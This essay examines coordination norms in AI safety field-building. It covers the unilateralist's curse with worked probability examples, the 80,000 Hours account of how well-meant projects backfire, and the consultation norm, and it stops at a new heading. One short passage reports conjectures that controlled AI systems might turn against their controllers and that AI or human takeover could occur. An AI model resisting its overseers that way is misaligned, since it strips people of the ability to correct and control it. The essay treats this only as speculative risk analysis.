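# Coordination Norms in AI Safety Field-Building and the Gatekeeping Critique

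## Who builds the AI safety field, and why they came to fear doing harm

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic damage, whether because the systems pursue goals nobody intended or because people misuse them. Much of that effort is research. People in the field use the term *field-building* for the work of finding, teaching and paying researchers, and of persuading others that the subject deserves attention. The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. Its topic page *Building the field of AI safety* defines field-building broadly, as anything that aims to grow, shape or otherwise improve AI safety as an intellectual community. *Outreach* is the part of field-building that teaches people who are not yet in the field about AI risk, such as students, academics,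 officials or the general public.

Field-building appeals to people partly because someone who brings two equally able people into the field seems to do more for it than she could through her own research. *Now what?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" and accepts it up to a point. The limit is that if everyone recruited, nobody would be left to do the research.

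MATS, a nonprofit that trains researchers, is a prominent example. According to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, its call for applications, fellows spend ten weeks under a mentor from a company such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, or from an independent group. They receive $5,000 a month, another $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. The autumn 2026 cohort is the first with a track for people who want to start organisations. MATS added the track because, according to its *Founding and Field-Building*, the field has more promising ideas than managers to run them, and money is arriving faster than anyone can put it to use. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the model-testing group Apollo Research, says in *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". This testimonial is fairly specific, though it appears in a recruitment notice.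 Other programmes ask less of a newcomer. SPAR, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes it, pairs people with mentors for a first research project. BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organisation in 2022, started making fast, small grants to new projects and individuals this year.

The field's money comes from a few grantmakers. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from summer 2026, lists Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) as by far the largest. Its funds come mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The others include Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises other donors, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, and smaller funds for individuals and new projects. Research groups work in nonprofits, universities, AI companies and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Campaign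 groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI address the public and politicians, sometimes through street protests. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* opens with a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. Individual organisers, such as a student who starts a reading group or an engineer who plans a course, newsletter or campaign, have the least money and the fewest contacts. Most of the advice about caution is addressed to people like them.

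### A small circle with few funders

In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, Leicht traces the policy side of the field to the overlap between effective altruists and rationalists, a community concerned with reasoning well that grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. As late as 2021, Leicht writes, their view that AI would advance quickly and could be very dangerous was unusual enough to hold them together. Very few funders supported them, chiefly Open Philanthropy and, for a time, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Recruits came through a handful of channels, mostly major universities in the English-speaking world, and groups such as the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours encouraged them to join.

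Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe the same growth from outside. They open with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. She then notices that the community that shaped her career is also shaping what companies, journalists and governments think about AI. In their account, web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions reinforce one another, so the activities that recruit people also produce the ideas they come to share. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* calls the result a "parallel universe for knowledge creation", where young researchers can train, find funding and publish without going through a university.

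*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field grew from about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, of whom about 600 did technical work. Only five of the 70 entries on its technical list date from before 2016. The totals are rough. One commenter, an academic working on technical safety, objected that the count misses people who do safety work without the label, and another said that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people counted at his institute should have been included. Neither correction looks likely to reverse the trend.

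The field's small beginnings matter because a small field shares one reputation. Leicht's example is SB 1047, a Californian bill to regulate the most advanced models. Some safety organisations campaigned hard for it, and he argues that when the attempt backfired, most of the others "got caught in the blast" because outsiders could not tell them apart. This is one analyst's reading of a political defeat, and it doesn't show how much the others lost, but it describes the situation that makes people in the field nervous about what other organisations do.

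### How well-meant projects do damage

The fullest statement of that nervousness is 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*. It defines harm counterfactually, so a project does harm if the world ends up worse than it would have been without the project. For example, a first-year medical student who gives first aid to an injured pedestrian may visibly help but still leave the patient worse off, if a passerby who was about to call an ambulance puts the phone away as a result. Such harm is hard to notice and harder to prove because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

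80,000 Hours thinks the danger is concentrated in what it calls *fragile fields*. It lists these marks:

- The field has no settled reputation or direction.
- Feedback is poor, so people cannot tell whether they are succeeding.
- There is no expert consensus, and outsiders judge the problem by the people who work on it.
- Opponents can use one group's mistakes to discredit everybody.
- Discovering or spreading sensitive information can itself do harm.
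- Things are already going unexpectedly well, so that a random shock is more likely to hurt than to help.

Global health has few of these marks, since it is enormous, widely accepted as legitimate, and often has measurable results. At the other end, 80,000 Hours says that policy and strategy for transformative AI "might be the very riskiest" area it recommends. It gives four reasons: people dispute whether the problem is real, the area has no established reputation, success is hard to measure, and much of the work is coordinating groups with conflicting interests. The judgement rests on these reasons to expect accidents, not on a count of AI projects that went wrong. Some of the reasons have weakened. Governments now run AI safety institutes, and the field has grown from a few dozen people to more than a thousand, which makes it harder for one newcomer to divert.

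The article then lists six ways to cause harm. The first is making mistakes through inexperience or poor judgement. 80,000 Hours gives the example of its own early years, when it hired too fast and marketed itself before it had a product people wanted. It also includes here the unilateralist's curse: when any one of several people can take an action alone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens. The second way is damaging reputations, as Sam Bankman-Fried did. He was the head of FTX and had said he was earning money in order to give it away. Prosecutors charged him with fraud in December 2022, and every cause he had associated himself with suffered.

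The third route is resource diversion. A project run by an unusually good salesperson may do useful direct work but still cause net harm by drawing staff and donations away from something better. The fourth is lock-in. 80,000 Hours once promoted "earning to give" because it brought easy publicity, and years later, after several corrections, many people still thought this was its main advice. A project can also crowd others out. 80,000 Hours believes that announcing its research on high-impact careers delayed anyone else in effective altruism who might have started the same thing. The last route is a wider failure of coordination. Existing members have to spend time coordinating with each new arrival, and trust is harder to maintain in a large or changing group.

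The evidence for these harms is uneven. The FTX collapse is a matter of public record, though the damage it did to AI safety is hard to separate from the damage to effective altruism generally. The stories about 80,000 Hours are first-hand admissions, and an organisation has little reason to invent its own mistakes. But by its own account, most of its early blunders "just slowed us down" and left no permanent mark on the wider field. The claim about crowding out is a guess about what other people would have done, and the article supports the claim about resource diversion with general reasoning but no examples. The ordinary beginners' mistakes described here were mild, and the one disaster came from a billionaire whom the field knew well and whose money it had taken.

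A defender of caution can reply that averages are beside the point. Effective altruists commonly hold that a small number of projects do most of the good. *Counterproductive altruism*, another forum post, adds that a small number may also do most of the harm, so a whole class of projects could be harmful on balance even if nearly every one went well. The arithmetic is correct, but whether outreach about AI is such a class depends on how bad its worst cases are and how often they occur, and neither can be inferred from the post's argument.

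One of 80,000 Hours' own "biggest concerns" about the article is that it will discourage people from starting valuable projects. The organization expects cautious readers, who need the warning least, to take it most seriously. It adds that running a few university events requires less scrutiny than campaigning for a major change in government policy.

### What could go wrong with AI safety in particular

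The six routes would also apply to a malaria charity, though less strongly. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, lists harms specific to AI safety. Most of the harms in the 80,000 Hours article come from doing something badly or at the wrong time, but many of Schmied's would follow even if people did the work well.

He begins with governance, where bad regulation could make things worse, centralising power raises the risk of authoritarianism, and dispersing it raises the risk of misuse. Activism can polarise people against the cause. Weak or misleading safety work can make companies look more responsible than they are ("safety-washing"), and growth and professionalisation may make the field less honest. Safety research can also speed up AI itself. Critics have said this of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's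 judgements of their answers, and now say it of interpretability research and capability testing. His longer-term concerns are that a takeover by humans might be worse than one by AI, that attempts to control AI systems might turn the systems against their controllers, and that controlling future AIs may wrong them if they have welfare of their own.

Schmied opens with Holden Karnofsky's remark that the odds of one's work in this area doing good are "worse than 51/49". Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, the charity evaluator out of which Open Philanthropy grew. In *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks on how safety work can backfire, he explains that he fears both AIs and the wrong humans taking over the world, and that a measure against one can make the other more likely. He thinks small things can do harm too: "Just literally working in safety and being annoying, you might do net harm."

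Very little of this is documented. The items about resentful AIs, AI welfare and human takeover are conjectures about systems and events that do not yet exist. Polarisation and safety-washing could be observed today, but Schmied gives no examples, and the commenter who most strongly accuses Anthropic of safety-washing offers no evidence. Schmied puts perhaps 60% on the field having done more good than harm so far, and says he holds that number very loosely. He thinks his colleagues are overconfident and too inclined to act, which is the opposite of 80,000 Hours' worry.

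Only one of the feared harms is well documented. Schmied writes that safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the leading developers of the systems that worry the field. The New York Times' *Who's Who Behind the Dawn of the Modern Artificial Intelligence Movement* (2023) reports that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, met the investor Peter Thiel at an annual conference that Yudkowsky hosted and Thiel funded, and won his backing there. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, also credits Yudkowsky with that connection, and with inspiring one of DeepMind's co-founders. Hagey links Yudkowsky to OpenAI as well, through Thiel's influence on Sam Altman, but such influence is harder to establish than an introduction followed by an investment. Anthropic's connection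 to safety is open, since former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021 with safety as its declared purpose.

The record shows that Yudkowsky contributed to the creation of these companies. To call that a harm, one must also show that they would otherwise have come later or not at all, and that this would have been better. Hassabis might have found another investor without the introduction. The introduction also did some good, because DeepMind gave early alignment researchers money, time and prestige that universities could not match, as Transformer's essay on insularity points out. If the contribution was a harm, it is a difficult case for the usual advice that beginners should ask experienced people first. Yudkowsky was about as senior as anyone in the small world of AI risk at that time, so beginners who followed that advice would have gone to him.

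### Three habits and a complaint

Three habits grew out of these fears. Under the *consultation norm*, people planning a project that might do harm first seek the views of experienced people. Funders compare notes and try to settle who should do what, so that projects don't conflict or overlap. New ventures start as *staged pilots*, small and limited versions that show whether to expand, change course or stop. Critics call this *gatekeeping*, control by a few people over who may enter the field, what gets funded and which ideas others take seriously. They say it hands power to a few funders and established organisations, slows newcomers down and shuts out approaches that depart from what the main funders and organisations currently favour. Parts of this criticism have respectable support. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that scholars have faulted the field's ties to effective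 altruism and rationalism for breeding ideological sameness and excluding outsiders, though it adds that the field has since broadened. Leicht, who is friendlier to the field, says that the same funders, with the same notion of a good organisation, chose which organisations would get started. He regards this as sound early strategy that outlived its usefulness. But the field's homogeneity could have other causes. A few donors recruiting from a few universities might have produced much the same field even without a consultation norm.

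## The unilateralist's curse: the formal case for not acting alone

The unilateralist's curse can arise even when everyone involved is experienced, careful and unselfish, although 80,000 Hours lists it among the mistakes of inexperienced people. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) introduces it with an imaginary case. Twenty countries can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that the downsides are too great, but the twentieth disagrees and sprays anyway, and the global temperature drops by almost one degree. This can happen even if all twenty countries are equally good at judging, because the one with the most optimistic estimate can act alone, and at least one of twenty estimates will probably be much too optimistic.

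One of their real examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits in 1859, partly to hunt them. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

This problem is closely related to what economists call the winner's curse in auctions. If the bidders' estimates of an item's worth are right on average, the highest estimate is usually too high, so the winner tends to overpay, and more bidders make it worse. Each bidder wants a bargain, but the people in Bostrom and colleagues' argument get a bad result even though they all want what is best for everyone.

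### Five well-meaning people and one bad project

Suppose that any of N people or organisations could start a project. Its true value to the world is V, which is positive if the project would do good and negative if it would do harm. Nobody can observe V, so each person relies on an estimate, which equals V plus their own random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. F(d) is the probability that an error is no larger than d.

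If the project is harmful, V is negative, and a person wrongly approves of it only when their error is larger than −V. So each person avoids the mistake with probability F(−V). If the errors are independent, all N people avoid it with probability F(−V)^N, and the chance that somebody goes ahead is:

1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the errors follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and V = −1, so the project's harm is about the size of a typical judge's error. F(1) is 0.84, so one person acting alone wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. With five equally accurate people, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42%, so the harmful project goes ahead 58% of the time. That figure is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

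The result depends a lot on how bad the project is compared with how badly people misjudge it. If V is −0.5, at least one of the five goes ahead 84% of the time, but this falls to 11% if V is −2 and to below 1% if V is −3. The model therefore predicts trouble with projects whose harm is moderate compared with the usual error in judging them, not that well-meaning people will do things that are obviously terrible. Even a disastrous project can count as moderate in this sense if its effects are hard enough to foresee.

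### Why a veto doesn't fix it

Requiring all five people to agree before anyone starts a project creates the reverse problem, because any one of them can then stop a good project. If V = +1, each person wrongly thinks the project harmful 16% of the time, so it is blocked 58% of the time. This is the spoiler case, which Bostrom and colleagues treat as the same curse with the sign reversed. They illustrate it with the Norse god Baldr, who could have left the underworld if everything in the world had wept for him, but one giantess refused. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council has a similar power, although national interest explains some of their vetoes.

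The same arithmetic gives the error rates for other ways of deciding, if everybody's errors are independent:

| Who decides | A harmful project (V = −1) goes ahead | A good project (V = +1) fails |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of five can start it | 58% | under 0.1% |
| Any one of five can stop it | under 0.1% | 58% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 3% |
| The average of five estimates | 1% | 1% |

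A majority vote among five people does well because it goes wrong only when at least three of them make the same mistake. Averaging their estimates does a little better, since it takes account of how strongly each person feels. But how someone uses other people's opinions matters as much as whether she asks for them. An organiser who consults four peers and drops the project at the first objection has given each of them a veto. If she goes by the balance of opinion instead, she gets most of the benefit of a vote.

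Which mistake matters more depends on the mix of proposals. If good and harmful proposals are equally common, and their benefits and harms are equally large, then letting anyone start a project and letting anyone stop it do equally badly, and both do worse than leaving the decision to one of the five. Letting anyone start beats a majority vote only if about 95% of proposals are good. The model doesn't establish the real percentage, so someone who thinks nearly all new outreach projects are at least mildly useful can accept the mathematics and still want people to start them without waiting for the group to agree.

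The low error rate of the vote also depends on the five people making different mistakes. If all five took their opinion from the same forum post, they share one error, and the vote goes wrong 16% of the time, as often as one person would. If half of the variance in their errors comes from a common source, a majority errs about 11% of the time, so most of the advantage of voting is lost. The shared variance also weakens the curse, lowering the chance that at least one of the five starts the harmful project from 58% to 41%, because all five are more likely to hold back. When people in a field read the same forums and trained under the same mentors, their opinions are less independent, so a vote among them is less reliable than its size suggests.

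### Sharing, discounting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a *principle of conformity*. When several people are working for the common good and any of them could act or block alone, each should do so less often, by enough that the group as a whole no longer acts or blocks too much. The principle applies equally to people with a veto, who should not block something merely because their own estimate of its value is slightly negative. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to comply.

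The simplest remedy is to talk. If the five people pool what they know and act on their joint estimate, they get the 1% error rate in the last line of the table. Bostrom and colleagues point out several limits. Talking takes time, and the people who could act may not know about each other. Sharing the information can itself be dangerous, as when the decision is whether to publish a recipe for a virus. And people who have heard all the same facts and arguments often still disagree.

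A person who can't talk to the others can still discount her own estimate. Sensible bidders do this at auctions by bidding less than they think the item is worth. The reasoning is that her decision matters only if nobody else would act, so she should ask what the project is worth in that case. If nobody else would act, the others all have lower estimates than hers, and hers is probably too high. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, the working paper behind the published article, give a formula for the size of the discount. Suppose the values of possible projects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, as the errors do. Then everyone should act only if their estimate is above a bar T, and the best bar is the one that maximises:

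∫ V · P(V) · [1 − F(T − V)^N] dV

P(V) is the frequency of projects of value V, and the square bracket is the chance that at least one of the N people has an estimate above the bar. The best bar is 0 for one person, 0.54 for two, and 1 (a full standard deviation) for four. With four people and a bar of 1, the harmful project from the earlier example goes ahead 9% of the time instead of 50%, while a good project with V = +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

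These bars are right only if everyone uses them, everyone knows roughly how many others could act, and nobody also corrects for the same bias in another way. Suppose five people adopt a bar of 1 and also insist on unanimity. Each then approves a good project with V = +1 half the time, but all five approve it only 3% of the time. A field could make this mistake without noticing if its newcomers have learned to distrust their own enthusiasm and also seek everyone's approval. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can do the calculation, since real projects rarely have a known numerical value.

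Their last remedy is to keep one's own opinion but defer in action, which they summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule that puts one person in charge will work to some extent, even a rule that the tallest person decides. In the worked example, that rule reduces the error rate from 58% to 16%. This is a modest argument for having a central decision-maker, and it does not depend on that person being wise.

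They suggest three more serious rules:

- Follow existing laws and customs, if these would prevent the problem when everyone followed them.
- Push for a majority vote among those who could act, and abide by it.
- If a vote is impossible, imagine one, and act only if you think you would win it.

Scientific journals have a custom that might counter the unilateralist's curse. After two studies that some people thought could help makers of bioweapons, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and to take outside advice on them. The agreement may have worked even though it had no legal force. The consultation norm in AI safety is a looser arrangement of the same kind.

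If no suitable institution exists, people can set one up. In mid-1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where the scientists broadly agreed on guidelines for continuing. This was good coordination, but it differed from a standing habit of deference because the people who stopped were the ones who would have done the work, they knew what they were waiting for, and they waited less than a year.

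### Whose opinion counts

Bostrom and colleagues do not specify who should vote on whether a project goes ahead. The natural choice is everyone who could carry it out, since they are fairly easy to identify. But if only three people could act and two are in favour, it seems wrong to let the three decide when almost all of the millions of people affected are against it. The vote could instead include everyone affected, or everyone competent to judge.

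The people who are able to act may also be a biased sample. Some of those who can't run a publicity campaign about AI risk chose not to learn how because they thought such campaigns were a bad idea. Leaving them out tilts the vote towards action. But there is also a case for excluding some people who can act. If one of five countries considering a climate project wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result, the other four may reasonably feel that it shouldn't have a say in what they do.

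Secrecy adds another difficulty, because nobody can ask outsiders whether to release dangerous knowledge without revealing it to them. The 2013 paper suggests imagining how outsiders would vote if they knew, but the person imagining those votes is the one who wants to act.

For outreach, how cautious the norm is in practice depends on who votes. A poll of experienced AI safety researchers about a street protest would include people whose reputations the protest might damage, but leave out most of the public the protesters want to reach. A poll of would-be organisers would have the opposite fault. Under the model, a claim that "the field" opposes a project deserves to be taken seriously only if the people it refers to know something about the matter and formed their opinions independently.

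### Would sensible people fall for it?

The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that the curse affects only people who act naively on their own impressions. It accepts that the formal result is correct and that Bostrom and colleagues themselves discuss much of this in their account of discounting. But it argues that people who mention the curse informally present it as something that happens to altruists in general.

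Its example is a group of n scientists, at least three of them, who could each write a paper that is equally likely to be good or bad for the world. Each gets a private hint that is right with probability p, which is more than a half. Suppose they all follow the simple rule of writing the paper if the hint is favourable. One of them has a favourable hint and thinks it over. Her decision makes no difference if somebody else is going to write the paper, so she can ignore that case. If nobody else is, then all the others must have had unfavourable hints. The chance that the paper is good, given her one favourable hint and their n − 1 unfavourable ones, is:

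1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^(n − 2))

With five scientists and hints that are right 75% of the time, this comes to less than 4%. She should stay silent, so rational people wouldn't follow the simple rule.

But they wouldn't all stay silent either. If everyone ignored their hints and did nothing, a scientist could learn nothing from the others' silence, and she might as well go back to trusting her hint. The stable solution is for each scientist with a favourable hint to write the paper with a certain probability, set so that if nobody else has written it, it is equally likely to be good or bad. In the post's example, there are fifteen scientists, the hints are 75% accurate, and they want the paper to appear only if it is more likely good than bad, which makes the probability about 15%.

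The result is elegant but weaker than the title suggests. Working through the example shows that the fifteen rational scientists publish a bad paper 43% of the time, compared with 99% for naive ones. They also fail to publish a good paper 18% of the time, which naive scientists would almost never do. On average they are wrong in 30% of cases, whereas one scientist deciding for everybody would be wrong in 25% and a majority vote of the fifteen in under 2%. Without communication, rationality stops the chance of disaster from rising towards certainty as the group grows, but does little else. The post also concludes that the group would do far better to vote. The objection therefore strengthens the case for talking to people first, though it also gives us less reason to assume that anyone who acts alone has got carried away.

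*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on whether real people behave naively. It reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants. Some gave scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and others had members of the public play economic games. In the cases studied, any one person could impose an outcome on the whole group, and everyone had the same goal but different information. Participants usually imposed the outcome too often, because they acted when it looked slightly better on their own information and gave too little weight to what others might know. But people also dislike being solely responsible for a bad result, and participants sometimes refused to impose an outcome that looked good. This reluctance reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

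One of the games suggests that naivety does most harm in large groups. A group must choose between two boxes, and box B opens if any single player asks for it. Each player gets a hint with a known reliability and decides how reliable it must be before she acts. *Unilateralist*, a course project by Baldava, simulates the game with a rough fit to the experimental data. At low stakes, its simulated players demand about 76% reliability in a group of three and about 77% in a group of forty, when the best thresholds would be about 75% and 96%. If these figures are even roughly right, people are cautious enough in a small group but barely more cautious in a large one. The AI safety field has nearly tripled in a few years, so habits that suited it in 2022 may now be too relaxed.

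However, these games leave out the effort that acting takes. A player only has to make a choice, but a real organiser has to spend months working, find money and risk looking foolish. These demands raise the threshold for acting and stop anyone whose estimate is only slightly positive. They also select for the most enthusiastic people, whom the curse predicts will be wrong.

### Galileo, Ellsberg and the trouble with conformity

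If the principle of conformity is good advice now, it should have been good advice in the past. Bostrom and colleagues admit that if one "backtests" it on history, the benefit is "not at all clear". Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone doing something that most contemporaries would have opposed. Their main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers and revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most people with clearance to read the papers presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, he would have lost it and kept quiet. The 2013 version also discussed Galileo, who on a strict reading of the principle should have listened to the Church and dropped his work on the movement of the Earth. Bostrom and colleagues called this implication "embarrassing", and the published version leaves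 him out.

They have several replies. We may remember the dissidents who turned out to be right and forget a larger number who did damage. Ellsberg might have won the vote if it had included outsiders such as the American public. Galileo's case may not fit the model, because it is unclear whether many others could have done what he did, or whether everyone involved cared only about the common good. The 2013 version also suggests that humanity may have been lucky, in effect making one long bet on science and innovation that paid off but could still have been unwise on the evidence available.

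The reply that matters most for AI safety is that the curse may offset other biases. If scholars of earlier centuries deferred far too much to authority, the curse may have brought the total amount of action closer to the right level by pushing a few of them to act. This reply leaves the mathematics intact but narrows the principle considerably, since it now helps only where people aren't already too timid. The 2013 version compares correcting one bias and leaving its opposite in place to wearing a new boot on one foot and an old moccasin on the other. Bostrom and colleagues think science today rewards originality so strongly that the old timidity may be gone.

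A critic can answer that anyone who acts alone still faces considerable pressure. Colleagues disapprove, funders lose interest, and it is hard to have an idea that is better than what everybody else is doing. On this view, a general warning against acting alone adds to this pressure, and people who oppose a project should say what harm they expect from it and why. That demand is reasonable whichever reading of the history is right, because "you may be the most optimistic of us" applies equally to every new project and so can't help anyone tell the good ones from the bad ones.

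The 2013 version includes another objection that the published article mostly drops. Conformity makes it easier for a group to act together, and some groups already have too much power. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could wreck it by walking out. The rest of society is better off if they do so on impulse, without asking what their colleagues think. Applied to established organisations, this is roughly the gatekeeping critique, which the 2013 version therefore anticipated. Its answer is again to widen the circle of people whose opinion counts.

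Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument and asks where it matters in practice. He thinks institutions have often already dealt with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on to the next stage of testing, even if many rivals are making the same decision, because later stages exist to catch the dangers. Most entrepreneurs overestimate their chances, but society benefits from their trying. The curse matters where such safeguards are missing, and Armstrong gives three examples: small chances of extreme harm, areas with little effective regulation, and new technologies. He says future AI involves all three.

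He means building AI, and talking to people about it is different. Some outreach does have something like a safety net. A dull newsletter loses its readers, and a misleading course will eventually have a student who knows better. But after a clumsy first meeting with a minister, there is no later stage at which somebody can catch the mistake.

### Does outreach fit the model?

The closest attempt to test the model against outreach concerns a neighbouring cause. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* considers groups that campaign for AI systems which might have morally significant mental states. It imagines ten such organisations, each 90% reliable, deciding whether to make the subject a national political issue before the science is ready. The chance that all ten hold back is only about 35%. If checking their own reasoning and then having other organisations check it cut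 each one's error rate from 10% to 3%, the chance would rise to about 74%. The essay concludes that digital minds advocacy meets the conditions for the curse and is vulnerable to it. Outreach about AI risk meets those conditions less consistently.

The model assumes that everyone wants the same thing. Most people in AI safety want to prevent a catastrophe, but someone who wants to halt AI development will judge a protest outside a company's office differently from someone who wants to make that company's models safer, even if they agree about what the protest will achieve. Neither has made an error that averaging their opinions could remove, so a vote settles whose strategy wins. Consultation can still turn up facts in a disagreement like this, but nobody has a reason under the model to defer.

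The assumption that people's errors are independent is also doubtful. Recruits have come through a few channels and learned from much the same material, so their mistakes are likely to overlap. As the example of five people with partly shared errors showed, overlap makes the curse milder but group judgement much less reliable. An organiser who wants useful advice would do better to ask a journalist, a civil servant and a safety researcher than to ask three safety researchers.

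The assumption that fits field-building worst is that a project has the same value whoever carries it out, since it plainly matters who runs a course or briefs a politician. The essay on digital minds argues that this makes the curse worse, because people with bad judgment or an unusual tolerance for risk will start more bad projects and probably also run them badly. But without the assumption, other people's inaction is also weaker evidence against a project. Suppose someone wants to run an AI safety course for Finnish civil servants. The absence of such a course is little evidence against it if hardly anyone else speaks Finnish and knows the civil service. It would be much stronger evidence if forty capable people had considered the course and decided against it. The essay advises asking whether others have had the idea and, if they have, why they didn't act on it.

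In the model, a project either happens or doesn't, and a second person starting it changes nothing. In much outreach, by contrast, the effects of each person's work add up. If fifty students could each start a reading group, one over-optimistic student produces one poor group and the others still do as much good as before, so the total depends on how good the fifty are on average. The curse applies to steps that one group can take on everybody's behalf, such as turning AI risk into a partisan issue or being the first to lobby a government about it. It is milder where the step is easy to undo, though Bostrom and colleagues point out that undoing it still has a downside.

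A project can also face both versions of the problem at once. If ten funders decide separately, a harmful project needs approval from only one of them, which is the usual form of the curse. If the same project needs money from one person, staff from another and an introduction from a third, any of the three can stop it, so the risk is that good projects get blocked. Which problem an organiser faces depends partly on how many funders there are and whether one funder's refusal deters the others.

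## Consulting peers before launching outreach

The consultation norm is the habit of asking experienced people before starting a risky project. It can mean four things, which differ in how much power they give those people.

The mildest form of consultation is asking for information. An organiser who wants to brief a ministry may learn that somebody else has an appointment there next month, which is a reason to wait whatever she thinks of that person's judgement. She can also treat her peers' opinions as evidence, even if their reasons don't persuade her. In both cases she still makes the decision. She loses sole control of it if she needs permission, which means the project can't start until somebody approves it, or if others have a veto, which means it goes ahead unless somebody blocks it.

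| What consultation means | Who decides | Effect of one objection | Effect of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for information | The organiser | None, unless it contains a fact she didn't know | She relies on what she already knew |
| Weighing judgement | The organiser | Lowers her estimate of the project | Changes little |
| Needing permission | Whoever must approve | Stops the project if it comes from that person | The project never starts |
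| Facing a veto | Anyone who can block | Stops the project | The project goes ahead |

Hardly anyone in AI safety has formal authority over other people's outreach. But when an organiser can't get money, staff or introductions without a peer's goodwill, consulting that peer amounts to asking permission, and the peer has an informal veto.

An organiser who weighs her peers' judgements, rather than giving each peer a veto, can treat the first objection as a strong reason to ask someone else but not yet a reason to stop. Suppose that good and harmful projects are equally common, and that the organiser and her peers each judge them correctly 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. If she approves of her own project, there is a 90% chance that it is good. One peer's objection lowers this to 50%, because two equally reliable judges now disagree. A second peer's objection would lower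 it to 10%, while a second peer's approval would return it to 90%.

In practice, asking peers for advice easily turns into giving them a veto. An organiser on the Effective Altruism Forum described asking a group of experts about a project idea. Many of them liked it, but some were worried. The organiser found the worries unconvincing but dropped the project anyway because the worried experts were more experienced. The organiser described this as modesty about their own judgement, but in effect it gave a minority a veto. Dropping the project may still have been right if the objectors knew much more than the supporters, or if the possible harm was much larger than the benefit.

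### What Dalton and Vollmer recommended

At the 2018 EA Global conference in London, Max Dalton and Jonas Vollmer, who both worked for effective altruism organisations, explained the norm in a talk about the less obvious harm that projects can do. They said several times that they weren't telling people to stop starting projects, and that their advice applied to existing organisations as much as to new ones.

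They recommended that an organiser first learn about her field and pick a project that suits her existing skills. The next step is to ask people in the community for feedback and make it easy to give, for example by sending a one-page summary. Dalton knew from experience that criticism is hard to hear and suggested taking a week or two to digest it. The last step is to change the plan if that seems wise. Vollmer admitted that he had once asked for a lot of feedback and then gone ahead with his original plan, and said he had seen others do the same.

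They were vague about whom to ask. In their one worked example, a researcher who could publish something dangerous asks the four colleagues who could also publish it. If all four think publishing is a bad idea, she should lower her estimate of its value and hold back. They didn't say in general how many objections should stop a project, but Dalton said a majority vote works better than requiring everyone to agree, which sets the bar too high. If people still disagree, the organiser decides. Dalton hoped most feedback would improve a project rather than determine whether it happened.

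Their example of a group that caused trouble was Intentional Insights, which wanted to get involved in effective altruism and, according to Dalton, did a lot of "spammy marketing". He thought one of the larger harms was the time senior staff at big organisations spent working out how to persuade the group to stop doing harmful things. Vollmer added that the community was short of managers, which made their time especially valuable. Dalton told the story from the organisations' side and didn't estimate how much time they lost. The example is also weak evidence for consulting early, because the difficulty seems to have been persuading the group, not reaching it.

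Consultation uses the same senior time. If forty newcomers each ask three senior people for an hour, that takes 120 hours, or three working weeks. If they instead send one-page summaries that take ten minutes to read and answer, the total is 20 hours, so Dalton's advice to keep the request short matters more than it may seem.

Near the end, Vollmer said that people who had heard the talk and thought they were unusually likely to coordinate well and not overlook these harms should probably go ahead with their projects. Dalton gave what he called the "slightly glib version", that being in the room was a good sign. He was half joking, but people who spend part of a conference learning how their projects might backfire are probably more careful than average.

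However, being in the room also meant that they had heard of effective altruism, could get to London and could find someone to ask. A student in São Paulo with the same plan and better judgement may have had none of these advantages. If established members treat contact with the community as a sign of good judgement, they will be most suspicious of the people who have nobody to ask. Vollmer's test doesn't solve this problem, because people apply it to themselves and overconfident people will conclude that they pass.

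### The email to Terence Tao

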